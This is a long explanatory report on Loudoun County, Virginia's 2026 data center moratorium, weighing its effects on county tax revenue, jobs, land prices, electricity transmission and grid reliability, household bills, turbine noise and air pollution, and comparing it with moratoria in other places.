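The equipment tax could produce a much larger shortfall without any change in Loudoun's land-use rules. Suppose companies had bought servers at an even pace for five years, then kept the old ones and bought none for a year. Under the current schedule, the equipment's taxable value would fall by about a third. That would reduce the $879 million in revenue by roughly $300 million, five times the pandemic shortfall. The loss would probably be larger after a boom, because more of the equipment would be new and about to lose value quickly. A handful of technology companies decide how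 much to spend on servers, and they could all cut back at once if AI earned less than they hoped.

The county has partly prepared for a drop in data center revenue. It had about $1.4 billion in reserves in 2025, slightly more than a year of that revenue. Umstattd told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that leaders had built the reserve so "that we did not become overly reliant" on the industry. Since 2023, the county has also paid tens of millions of dollars a year into a separate Revenue Stabilization Fund, which Wertz described to Marketplace as protection against "blips" when a revenue estimate is wrong. The fund could cover a bad year, but a long decline would eventually force the board to raise taxes or cut spending.

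How the county spends the money matters as much as how much it saves. Loudoun Coalition wants the county to slow spending growth and use "excess" data center taxes instead of new debt. The board has moved toward this. Its six-year construction program for 2027 to 2032 uses $1.25 billion in local taxes, $347 million more than the program that started two years earlier, while borrowing rises by only $64 million. If revenue fell, the county could postpone a road more easily than it could postpone salaries, and the same budget adds 188 permanent positions.

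Briskman is right that the county depends heavily on one volatile source of revenue, but the moratorium does little to change that. Existing data centers will keep paying nearly half of the county's taxes unless spending falls or other businesses grow. A permanent limit on new data centers would slow the growth of that dependence, but it would also leave the county with older buildings whose taxes rise only when their owners buy more expensive servers.

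### Jobs and investment

The industry's warnings concern more than taxes. The Data Center Coalition stresses investment and reputation. The Loudoun Chamber of Commerce's *Talking Points*, which predates the moratorium, predicts that slower growth would lead to job losses in the industry and among its suppliers.

Data centers employ few permanent workers. Google reported about 150 direct jobs at its two Loudoun data centers, according to Fortune's *Data center boom driving residents out* (2024). Across Virginia, the companies that report under the state's sales tax exemption had 9,395 employees in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). They invested $48.6 billion that year and added 1,610 jobs, or one for about every $30 million invested.

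Building data centers employs more people in Virginia than operating them, with 14,240 construction jobs and 12,140 operating jobs, according to an industry report cited in Northern Virginia Magazine's *Inside the divisive debate surrounding Northern Virginia's data centers* (2025). Don Slaiman, an official of the electrical workers' union, told City Journal that the industry was creating "six-figure blue-collar jobs" in Northern Virginia.

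The Chamber's figures for Loudoun in 2021 are 4,000 direct jobs, 6,686 construction jobs and 12,197 jobs that the industry "supported". The last figure is the least certain because it depends on a model of how much suppliers and workers spend, and on what those people would otherwise have done.

The warning about jobs therefore applies mostly to builders and electricians, many of whom would eventually lose their work in Loudoun under a permanent halt. During the moratorium they can still work on approved and exempt projects, so the gap in work would come later, when the delayed projects would have started construction. Some could commute to neighboring counties. Existing data centers would keep their staff.

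Investment was already moving elsewhere. Loudoun has 51 percent of the data center projects under construction in Virginia but only 16 percent of those proposed, according to Virginia Business. Companies choose sites years ahead, so the moratorium is very unlikely to have caused a shift that large. Scarce land, slow grid connections and the end of by-right approval are more likely reasons. The warning about reputation is harder to test because a company that quietly chooses another county leaves no record of its reasons.

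### Land and housing

In November 2025, a local businessman sold 97 acres in Loudoun for $615 million, according to City Journal. That is more than $6 million an acre, and over ten times what the parcel sold for four years earlier. One group of homeowners surrounded by data centers has asked the county to rezone their land so they can sell it together.

Housing developers can't easily compete at that price. At ten townhouses an acre, the land alone would cost over $600,000 per home. Land without data center zoning would cost $30,000 per home at $300,000 an acre, the top of Turner's range.

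The county also has a financial reason to prefer data centers to new homes, because data centers, as Turner told City Journal, "don’t put kids in our schools." Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* names housing shortages as a possible long-term result of unchecked data center growth but does not measure the effect.

The effect of data centers on land prices is probably large around Ashburn and small across the county as a whole. Data centers occupy about 3 percent of Loudoun's land, and much of the rest is rural land where the county's plan limits housing. A $6 million price also applies only where a company expects permission to build a data center. On land zoned for homes, the price should depend mainly on what homes sell for, unless buyers expect the board to rezone it. The moratorium might lower what speculators will pay by making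 rezoning less likely, but a temporary pause with a known end date probably won't lower it much.

### What the moratorium costs the county

The county does not appear to have published a forecast of the moratorium's effect on revenue. The fiscal 2027 projection allows a rough estimate. It works out to about $24 a year for each of the county's 53 million square feet of data centers.

**Existing buildings** lose nothing. They owe the same taxes with or without a moratorium, and their owners can replace servers without the board's permission.

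**Approved and exempt projects** can keep adding revenue. If companies finish 4 million to 5 million square feet in the ten months after the November vote, those buildings will eventually pay $100 million to $120 million a year. The 23 exempt projects could pay about $135 million a year once companies complete and fill them, assuming one average-sized building each. (The two amounts overlap, because some exempt buildings may open during the ten months.)

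The county's losses come from delayed projects. Of the 33 pending applications, 20 include data centers. If each includes one average-sized building, they total 4.8 million square feet and would generate about $120 million a year in tax revenue, or $60 million if the board would have refused half of them. A delay of about a year would therefore cost the county roughly $60 million to $120 million in total. The loss would be larger if many of the applications are for campuses, or if the backlog extends the delay to 18 months.

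The lost revenue would probably show up around 2029 or 2030, with little effect on fiscal 2027, because most of these projects would have needed hearings, site plans and a year or more of construction even without a moratorium. The shortfall in the first year could approach $190 million, because new buildings open with new servers, which the county taxes most heavily. The county would recover some of that the following year, when the delayed buildings opened with new servers instead of year-old ones.

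On Umstattd's scale, $60 million to $120 million equals a one-year increase of 3.5 to 7 percent in real estate tax bills, or about $200 to $400 for the average homeowner. The reserves could cover that amount. The Chamber's prediction of higher taxes is more plausible if companies abandon their plans instead of waiting, since the county would lose about $24 million a year for every million square feet not built.

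### The state's exemption and its new electricity tax

Loudoun taxes servers every year, but Virginia exempts them from sales tax. The exemption also covers software, cooling equipment and backup generators. To qualify, a data center operator signs an agreement with VEDP, the state's investment agency, to meet minimum levels of investment and job creation. Companies reported saving $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $1.29 billion the year before. At the same ratio of savings to purchases, the imaginary company would save about $59 million on its first $1 billion of servers, more than twice the county's first-year equipment tax on them.

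*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that opponents say the exemptions cost much more than data centers generate in property taxes. The exemptions' statewide cost of $1.94 billion is more than Loudoun's $1.3 billion in data center property taxes, but this comparison leaves out property taxes in every other county, as well as the income and sales taxes that workers pay.

The Department of Taxation estimates that the investments companies made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce a total of $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against $3.2 billion in savings from the exemption. Localities will collect $3.6 billion of that revenue and the state $1.7 billion. Loudoun therefore gains from an exemption that the state mostly pays for, which helps explain why county officials and state senators see it differently.

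The case for the exemption also depends on how much investment would have come without it. The department assumes that 90 percent would have gone elsewhere, an estimate JLARC made in 2019. By the department's figures, the exemption stops paying for itself if more than about a quarter of the investment would have come to Virginia anyway. That seems possible in Loudoun, which has fiber and nearby customers, but less so in a remote county.

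Virginia nearly failed to pass a budget in 2026 because the Senate wanted to repeal the exemption and the House of Delegates wanted to keep it. Rizer urged legislators to keep the state's word to companies that had invested because of the exemption, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. Senators then proposed a fee on diesel generators instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*.

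In June the two chambers kept the exemption and added a tax, effective 1 July, of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. Governor Abigail Spanberger said it would ensure that the industry "pays its fair share", according to Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million, so the state would need about six years to recover the $59 million it gave up on the first servers.

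The state can keep only $600 million a year from the electricity tax and must return anything above that to data center operators, according to Virginia Business. About 62 data centers, each drawing 100 megawatts around the clock, would reach the limit. Legislators budgeted for the full $600 million in each of the next two years, so they evidently expect to reach it. Once revenue reaches the limit, delaying a new data center in Loudoun would not reduce what the state keeps from the tax.

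## Electricity, noise and air pollution

A data center in eastern Loudoun can wait years for electricity. Power enters the county on transmission lines, mostly at 230 or 500 kilovolts (thousands of volts). The Central Pines Regional Council estimates that a 230-kilovolt line carries about 750 megawatts and a 500-kilovolt line about 2,100. The larger line could supply 21 data centers like the imaginary one near Ashburn, which needs 100 megawatts.

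A substation lowers the voltage, typically to about 34.5 kilovolts. Cables carry the power to the building, where transformers lower the voltage again. The power then passes through banks of batteries on its way to the servers. If the supply fails, the batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start.

The State Corporation Commission (SCC), not the board, decides the route of any transmission line of 138 kilovolts or more, according to Dominion Energy. By law, Dominion must serve every customer, so it can make a data center wait but can't turn it away. When enough customers are waiting, Dominion asks the state to approve another line.

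The board therefore has direct control over the power supply only through substations. Including them in the moratorium can also affect data centers that the board has already approved. Some of the 12 pending applications that cover only a substation may be for approved data centers that need one to get grid power.

### The shortage since 2022

In August 2022 Dominion told data center companies that it could not expand transmission in eastern Loudoun fast enough for some of their new buildings. Two new 500-kilovolt lines would not be finished until 2026, according to the real estate news site GlobeSt. The news stunned developers, because Dominion had assured them of power. The shortage did not extend to the rest of Northern Virginia, so the immediate problem was a lack of transmission lines around Ashburn rather than of power plants.

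Michael Turner told Murph that Dominion was surprised too. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., had told Dominion that it had underestimated how much it would need to build. By then, power requests for new data centers had reached 60 megawatts or more, twice the earlier norm.

Loudoun's data centers now draw up to 4,248 megawatts, according to Dominion's part of the presentation *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). In 2022 the whole Northern Virginia cluster had a capacity of about 1,900 megawatts. Demand across Dominion's zone of the PJM grid reached a record 25,192 megawatts on 3 July 2026. Loudoun's data centers could account for about a sixth of that, though their peak may have come at a different time.

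Existing data centers average about 80 watts per square foot, based on 4,248 megawatts across 53 million square feet. The imaginary data center, with 100 megawatts in 250,000 square feet, would use 400 watts per square foot. Floor space therefore doesn't reliably show how much electricity new buildings will need. The 4 million to 5 million square feet that companies might finish during the moratorium would draw 320 to 400 megawatts at the existing average, but 1,600 to 2,000 megawatts at the imaginary building's rate, which is nearly the capacity of a 500-kilovolt line.

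Lines with a total capacity of 9,300 megawatts already enter Loudoun, more than twice what its data centers use. According to the Central Pines slides, not all of that power goes to Data Center Alley. The lines also serve other customers, and Dominion needs spare capacity so the rest of the grid can cope when a line fails.

Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* reports that PJM expects summer peak demand to grow more in Dominion's zone than in any other between 2026 and 2030, mostly because of data centers. The anonymous Compute Law Blog, citing an SCC filing, reports that large customers had asked Dominion for 70,000 megawatts by February 2026, nearly three times the record peak. The amount of growth is hard to predict from these requests, and companies will probably never use all of that power, since a developer can request it at several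 sites and build at only one.

Turner told Murph that Dominion is building seven new lines in Loudoun. Another company, Valley Link, wants to run a 765-kilovolt line through the west of the county, which has few data centers. The supervisors passed a resolution against the line's current form on 15 September, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun Officials Meet on Proposed Transmission Line Route* (2026), but the SCC will decide.

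### The Golden–Mars line

The county has fought hardest over a power line between the Golden and Mars substations. The line would complete what Dominion calls a "reliability loop" around the data centers in Ashburn. Part of its route runs beside homes in Loudoun Valley Estates.

Vicky Hu, who lives there, went to an open house in 2024 and left believing the lines would run underground. "So, we really did not pay attention," she told Murph. Dominion dropped every underground route about a month before it applied to the SCC in March 2025, according to the lawyer for Hu and her homeowners' association.

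The SCC approved an overhead line on 9 April 2026. Dominion estimated that it would cost $513 million, while a county witness's estimates for a partly buried line went up to $1.5 billion, according to States Newsroom's *SCC approves Loudoun transmission line, nixes undergrounding; final route to be determined* (2026). The commissioners also found that burying the line would take years longer, that the geology was difficult, and that there was no site for the equipment where the line would go underground. Legislators had just passed a pilot program for burying four lines, with localities sharing the extra cost. The SCC declined to apply it to this line because the evidence did not show that burial was feasible.

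The commissioners preferred Route 4, which follows a floodplain and has no homes within 100 feet of its center line. But it crosses school property near Rock Ridge High School and Rosa Lee Carter Elementary, so Dominion needed the school board's consent. The commissioners considered the alternative, Route 3A, worse "by almost every objective measure". It would put a pole at least 165 feet tall in Hu's backyard.

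The school board had earlier opposed lines on its land unless Dominion buried them. On 24 June the school board and the county asked the SCC to wait until mid-August, and the county withdrew from the request a day later. The commissioners refused and approved Route 3A on 29 June, finding that more delay "unreasonably jeopardizes" reliable service, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *SCC Approves Route 3A for Golden-Mars Transmission Line Project*.

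The homeowners' association had already made Route 3A harder to build by giving the school board about 12.7 acres on 23 June, six days before the order. On 13 July the school board adopted a policy against new transmission lines on its property, except those it considers in the best interests of students, staff and the community. Murph writes that Route 3A now appears closed as well. If Dominion needs the school board's consent to cross the donated land, the board can block Route 3A, the SCC's second choice, as it blocked the first.

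The school board and the association asked the SCC to reconsider, but it ruled on 20 July that the project could not wait, *Dominion’s ‘Golden to Mars’ project in Loudoun could reach Va. Supreme Court* (WTOP News, 2026) reports. Only the Supreme Court of Virginia can hear an appeal from the SCC. *Battle over Loudoun County power lines heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that local officials and a homeowners' association filed one in late October. Hu has filed a separate appeal.

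The opponents will probably struggle to get the line buried. In February the same court upheld the SCC's approval of two other overhead lines in Loudoun, which the county had wanted underground, in *Lansdowne Conservancy v. State Corporation Commission* (Justice Chafin, 2026). The opponents may do better with the school board's property rights or a different route.

Suhas Subramanyam, who represents Loudoun in Congress, proposed three routes for the power line in October, along Route 606 or west of the runways at Dulles airport. Some of that land belongs to the federal weather agency, NOAA. The agency's administrator said in July that it had no technical objection to a power line there, although people had told Subramanyam it would never allow one, according to Heckt (2026), in *Subramanyam questions Loudoun transmission line route process*. A new route would still need study, and Dominion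 says that failing to finish the line by June 2028 could damage equipment and violate PJM's requirements.

On 5 November the board approved the Golden substation, one end of the Golden–Mars line that the county is trying to change. Critics warned that the approval could weaken the county's legal challenge, according to All Virginia News. The substation would still have a use without Golden–Mars, because one of the two lines that the court upheld in February also ends there.

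The supervisors have more influence over transmission lines when they approve data centers than they do years later, when someone proposes a route. Once a company has its building and a right to electricity, the SCC considers whether the grid needs another line without reconsidering whether Ashburn needed another data center. Amy Weinhouse, a lawyer for the Piedmont Environmental Council, objects that the SCC reviews each line separately and never analyzes their combined effect.

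### The disconnection of 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on the day the board asked for a moratorium, part of a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. Dominion's preliminary finding is that a connection overheated because its bolts had been tightened incorrectly. The resulting short circuit made the voltage dip across the area. The protective equipment and circuit breakers worked as intended. The equipment cut the line off within about a twentieth of a second, and the breakers then tried several times to reconnect it, but the fault was still there.

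Data centers in Loudoun and Prince William counties reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power. The first wave took 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts dropped off. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, a little less than the two waves combined, and calls the event the largest of its kind on its system.

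A sudden loss of customers is dangerous because power plants must match demand from moment to moment. When demand drops, the surplus pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment or cause more disconnections. PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. The data centers returned within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

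In each of two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. "These data centers are too sensitive to the kind of voltage ..." said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. According to Power Magazine, investigators found that the customers' own equipment made all the disconnections in the 2024 event. The utility therefore cannot solve the problem just by maintaining its lines better.

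The remedy is a "ride-through" requirement, which would oblige data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, doesn't yet have one for data centers. On 16 July, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first data center standards by the end of 2026. Those won't include ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. Loudoun's zoning has no practical role in setting this requirement, though permitting fewer data centers would reduce the number that could disconnect.

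### Who pays for the grid

A data center company pays for the equipment inside its own site, but Dominion has usually spread the cost of transmission lines across all its customers, including households. In a 2025 case about a substation for a single data center, SCC commissioner Kelsey Bagot called "who pays?" the "800-pound gorilla", according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulator Approves Electricity Transmission Line and Towers in Alexandria*. She wanted a thorough review of how the state divides these costs.

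JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share under the rates then in effect, but it estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. New power plants and lines cost more than old ones, and everyone's rates rise to cover them even if each group of customers pays in proportion to its use.

Electricity bills have already gone up. In November 2025 the SCC let Dominion raise its base rates, which adds about $11 a month in 2026, and about $2 more in 2027, to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Data centers account for only part of the increase. UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS* argues that their demand for power is almost the only reason rates are rising in Loudoun. That is probably an overstatement, because Dominion also has to buy fuel and replace old equipment.

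The same order also reduced the risk that households and other customers would have to pay for unused equipment if Dominion built for a data center that never opened or soon closed. From January 2027, customers that need 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments. If the imaginary company reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 50, it will pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity and 60 megawatts of generation.

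On 31 July 2026 the SCC also told Dominion to develop a policy under which large customers pay directly for certain "direct connect" transmission facilities, according to Dorsey's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026). The policy should cover much of what a utility builds for a single data center, but probably not a line like Golden–Mars, which the SCC approved to keep the wider grid reliable.

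The moratorium will do little to lower household electricity bills. A company that leaves Loudoun for another county in Dominion's territory will still need new power lines, and Loudoun households will still help pay for the shared ones. The state's new electricity tax does not lower bills either, because the money goes into the state budget.

### Vantage's gas turbines

Vantage Data Centers runs its VA2 site in Sterling on eight gas turbines while it waits for power from Dominion Energy. The turbines can generate 132 megawatts, and the computers can use up to 96, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*.

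Greg Pirio, who lives about 200 yards away, told Murph that Vantage invited the neighbors to a brewery in October 2022 to discuss its plans. Nobody mentioned turbines. The company had first proposed a data center of about 355,000 square feet, then asked for a rezoning and a special exception that let it build about 803,000. (Murph also calls VA2 a by-right project, which can be true only of the smaller version.)

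The 2023 approval covered the turbines because the zoning ordinance counted "associated utility infrastructure" as part of a data center, according to Development Docket's *Sterling, Va. residents press Loudoun County over gas-turbine data center* (2026). That wording was reasonable for a transformer or a backup generator, but it also let a company build a small power plant without asking the supervisors for permission.

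The turbines began normal operation in April 2024. Pirio remembers the noise starting around early 2025, when there may have been more servers to power. He describes a high-pitched whine followed by a lower sound. Residents have also reported fumes, black smoke, dry eyes and headaches. People can hear the turbines half a mile away, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump’s AI power pledge*.

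Vantage replied that the turbines are temporary. It said it had upgraded the turbines' exhaust louvers, moved and improved the sound panels along the walls, and installed thicker soundproofing. Neither the company's reply nor the residents' accounts include decibel readings, so it is hard to tell how much these changes helped.

Noise readings might miss some of what bothers people. Noise rules commonly use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. On that scale, an 80-decibel hum at 63 hertz counts as only about 54 decibels. But low sounds pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a data center could meet such a limit while its neighbors still hear it in their bedrooms. Loudoun officials acknowledge that the current zoning rules don't handle low-frequency sound well, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews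 Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026). Phase 2 is supposed to address this.

Grid power would replace the turbines. Dominion's agreement to connect VA2 in about two years won over Koran Saines, who represents Sterling on the board. In September he had persuaded colleagues to delay the Golden substation because he wanted a better design. Before the November vote, he said the plan would help relieve an "unbearable situation". Opponents doubted that the promise was documented well enough.

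### What the turbines emit

The Piedmont Environmental Council commissioned a study of the pollution from VA2. *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) focuses on fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs and enter the blood. The study estimates that if the site emitted as much as its permit allows, it would cause 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths a year across the region and $53 million to $99 million in annual health damage. The average concentration of fine particles would rise most in Sterling, by 0.137 micrograms per cubic meter.

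The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which had issued the permit, answered in Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). Its best point is that VA2 emits much less than the permit allows:

| Pollutant | Emissions in 2025 (tons) | Annual limit (tons) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 38.9 | 56.5 | 69% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 44.7 | 95.0 | 47% |
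| Sulfur dioxide | 13.3 | 19.2 | 69% |
| Carbon monoxide | 20.3 | 41.8 | 49% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 12.1 | 42.9 | 28% |

DEQ calculated these figures from the turbines' operating hours rather than measuring emissions continuously. For nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and organic compounds, it used emissions tests done over ten days in 2024. It had no test result for fine particles, so it assumed the highest rate the permit allows, and the true figure for them may be lower.

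DEQ also argued that the study overstated the health damage at least tenfold. It halved the estimate to reflect actual emissions, then divided by five because InMAP, a pollution model used in the study, had overpredicted at least fivefold in another case. But DEQ could make that comparison at only one location. Cork and Dominici also got their dollar figures from a different model, COBRA, which DEQ considers even less accurate, though it did not measure the error.

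A smaller correction is easier to defend. Cork and Dominici expect the harm to scale with emissions. If the harm falls to between 47 and 69 percent of their estimate, in line with emissions of nitrogen oxides and fine particles, the damage comes to about $25 million to $68 million a year. Errors in the model could make the actual damage much higher or lower.

The two sides also disagree about whether such small increases matter. Fine particles at Loudoun's monitor averaged 6.4 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024, below the federal standard of 9, and the increase modeled for Sterling is about 2 percent of that. DEQ thinks health effects are unlikely at these levels. Cork and Dominici cite studies that found harm below the standard and no safe threshold. Their position is more consistent with the federal standard than DEQ suggests, because the regulators who set it wrote that there was no "bright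 line" below which effects stop. The regulators were uncertain how large the effects are at low levels, but that uncertainty does not show that those levels are safe.

DEQ's response also deserves some suspicion. According to Wittenberg (2026), in *Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns*, the agency's director began organizing a critique before the study was public, and a staff member objected, "We aren't qualified to do that review." The response repeated arguments that Vantage had sent the director, though DEQ says it did not collaborate with the company. The study's sponsor was not neutral either, since it wants a statewide pause on data centers. In March 2026, DEQ began a separate air monitoring study in Loudoun and Prince William, which could give better evidence about the area's air but may not isolate the effect of one site.

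### Backup generators and water

VA2 also has at least 42 diesel generators. They run only for tests and emergencies, yet in 2025 they produced 40 percent of the site's nitrogen oxide emissions (17.7 of 44.7 tons).

In July 2026 an emergency disabled the turbines, and Vantage ran the diesel generators instead. When Pirio complained, DEQ's director replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions", according to Northern Virginia Magazine. Saines then proposed that county staff look for ways to regulate backup generators.

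Most data centers use the grid and run their diesel generators far less than VA2 runs its turbines, but there are many such data centers. If all the data centers that disconnected on 22 July had used generators the size of Vantage's, they would have needed nearly 1,400 running at full power. A ride-through requirement would therefore reduce air pollution slightly as well as help the grid.

Virginia has applied stricter pollution limits to generators at new and expanding data centers since 1 July 2026. Companies including Amazon, Google and Vantage filed 19 applications in time to use the old limits, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*. The generators in those applications could be in use for decades.

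Water use has caused less conflict. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers use about as much water as a large office building, or less, though a few use far more because of how they cool their equipment. The county plans to revise its water policies for data centers in Phase 2.

### What county rules could change

The supervisors have the most power over noise and what a company may build on its site. The state and the grid's regulators control most of the rest.

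| Problem | Who mainly controls it | What county zoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Route of a transmission line | SCC | Limit the data centers that create the need for it |
| Sudden disconnections | NERC and federal regulators, with PJM and Dominion | Almost nothing |
| Household electricity bills | SCC | Almost nothing |
| Noise from new data centers | Board of Supervisors | Set limits that include low frequencies, and require studies and more distance from homes |
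| Noise from existing data centers | County staff, under current rules, and the courts | Regulate later expansions |
| Pollution from turbines and generators | DEQ | Decide whether a site may have a power plant at all |
| Water use | The water utility and state regulators | Favor cooling systems that use less |

New rules would therefore help future neighbors more than Pirio. He could sue Vantage for private nuisance, which means interfering with a person's use and enjoyment of their home. Emma Dietz, a lawyer whose firm has brought such claims in New York, told Murph that round-the-clock noise can qualify. Dominion says it needs two years to connect the site, and a lawsuit could take that long.

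The most useful change might be to the definition that let Vantage build its turbines. If the ordinance treated a gas plant as a separate use that needed its own special exception, the supervisors could approve a data center but refuse its gas plant. Neighbors would also learn about the turbines at a public hearing.

Restricting both on-site power and substations would leave a new data center with no quick source of electricity. Restricting only substations could push companies to use more turbines. Vantage chose turbines because the grid could not supply VA2, and approving a substation gave the board its best chance of removing them.

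## Moratoria elsewhere and their effect on construction

By 29 July 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had identified 54 local moratoria on data centers across the United States, according to S&P Global (2026). Loudoun, which has far more data centers than its neighbors, adopted its own almost four months later. It has about 250, while Montgomery County, across the Potomac River in Maryland, had at least four when it adopted its moratorium.

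### How the terms compare

The table sets Loudoun's moratorium beside five others from the summer and fall of 2026.

| Place | Length | What it stops | What it leaves alone | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Va. | 12 months | Data center and substation applications that need a board vote | Exempt projects and, probably, site plans | Board vote |
| Chesapeake, Va. | 8 months | Data center applications that need discretionary approval | By-right projects | City vote |
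| Montgomery County, Md. | 18 months | Sites of 25 megawatts or more without building permits | Smaller sites and existing data centers | County law |
| Prince George's County, Md. | 2 years | Data center development | — | Council resolution |
| Anne Arundel County, Md. | 15 months | New data center development | Expansion of existing data centers | Council vote |
| New York State | About a year, with no fixed end | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Local permits, complete applications and some research, medical and industrial sites | Governor's order |

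A size threshold would have changed Loudoun's moratorium greatly. The county's data centers together draw up to 4,248 megawatts, or about 17 megawatts per building, so the average one would fall below both Montgomery's threshold and New York's. Montgomery partly addresses this by counting a group of buildings together, according to The Banner. Newer data centers are also much larger than the average, and most campuses would probably exceed either limit.

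Anne Arundel's exemption would have mattered even more. Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, reports that the county council voted unanimously for a measure that lets existing data centers expand. In Loudoun, the same exemption would have let dozens of companies keep adding buildings, as Quantum Park LLC, one of the two companies suing Loudoun, wanted to do.

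New York's order applies statewide but stops only one kind of permit. The order, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July, pauses the Department of Environmental Conservation's review of incomplete applications for new sites and expansions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Towns can still approve projects. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the exempt research sites, which include Empire AI, a computing consortium.

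The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Developers in New York can't be sure when the state will resume reviewing their applications. Loudoun's moratorium has an end date, but developers there don't yet know what rules will apply then.

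Montgomery's moratorium began as an executive order too. In June, County Executive Marc Elrich paused permits for six months. Atmosphere Data Centers, which wants to build a campus in Dickerson, appealed, arguing that he had exceeded his authority. On 28 July, after public hearings, the council unanimously replaced the order with an 18-month law. Companies can challenge laws in court, so council president Natali Fani-González was probably too confident in telling The Banner, "They can't appeal it." But Atmosphere can no longer argue that one official acted alone. Counties have less power in Virginia, so a hearing and a vote don't settle whether Loudoun may impose a moratorium.

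The council also passed a zoning bill that bars large data centers until it decides where they may go. If Montgomery's planners are late, this bill should keep new projects out even after the 18 months end. Loudoun has no similar measure, so if its staff are late with Phase 2 and the board doesn't extend the moratorium, companies can seek special exceptions under the old standards.

### Prince William County without a moratorium

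Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor to the south, has been restricting data centers by refusing projects and changing its zoning. On 7 July its supervisors unanimously refused to amend the comprehensive plan for Dulles South, a development of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

On 22 September the Prince William County supervisors voted, again unanimously, to end by-right approval of data centers. By-right approval may survive inside the county's Data Center Opportunity Zone. Lewis, in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*, describes the change as countywide but also reports that the new permit requirement applies outside the zone. The county created the zone in 2016 so that companies could build there without special permission, and the supervisors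 have now made it smaller. Companies with existing site plans can continue. The supervisors also rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road that night.

The county's biggest reversal came through the courts. In December 2023 its board of supervisors narrowly rezoned 2,139 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield for the PW Digital Gateway, a proposed complex of 37 data centers with 22 million square feet of floor space. Residents sued, and a judge ruled in August 2025 that the county had not given proper notice of the vote. An appeals court agreed on 31 March 2026. Two weeks later the supervisors decided to stop defending the rezoning in court, which had cost the county $1.72 million, according to The Washington Times (2026). The two developers could still appeal without the county.

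The Digital Gateway would have been more than 40 percent as large as all of Loudoun's data centers combined. If each pending data center application in Loudoun is for one building of average size, the county's moratorium delays about 4.8 million square feet. A mistake over public notice may therefore stop more than four times as much construction as the moratorium delays.

Prince William's approach has a firmer legal basis, because everyone accepts that a Virginia board may refuse a rezoning or a special permit, but it depends more on who holds office. The supervisors approved the Digital Gateway in the last weeks of Ann Wheeler's term as chair. She had already lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of the project, who took over in January 2024. Staff must also keep reviewing applications while they rewrite the rules. A county can still be sued for refusing individual projects,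 as Loudoun's two pending lawsuits show. Kenny Boddye, a Prince William supervisor, apparently saw some value in a pause, since he asked the state in August for the authority to impose one.

### Pressure from the state and Washington

Virginia's legislature considered a temporary statewide moratorium on data center construction in 2026 and carried the bill over to the 2027 session, according to Murph. Governor Spanberger opposes a statewide ban, so the bill's prospects are poor. If it passed, it would normally take effect on 1 July 2027, when Loudoun's moratorium would have only two and a half months left. The county's 12 months run from 15 September 2026, not from the November vote. A law giving counties clear authority to pause applications would be more useful to Loudoun, particularly if staff needed more time.

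At least 15 states have considered moratoria, and almost half of the attempts have failed, Murph reports, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. New York's legislature passed a bill broader than the order Hochul signed, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

President Trump is the strongest opponent of local limits. On 31 August he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and urged them to "let Data Reign". ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) reports that he had also called the pause on new projects by Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, a mistake. Trump added that other communities wanted the data centers.

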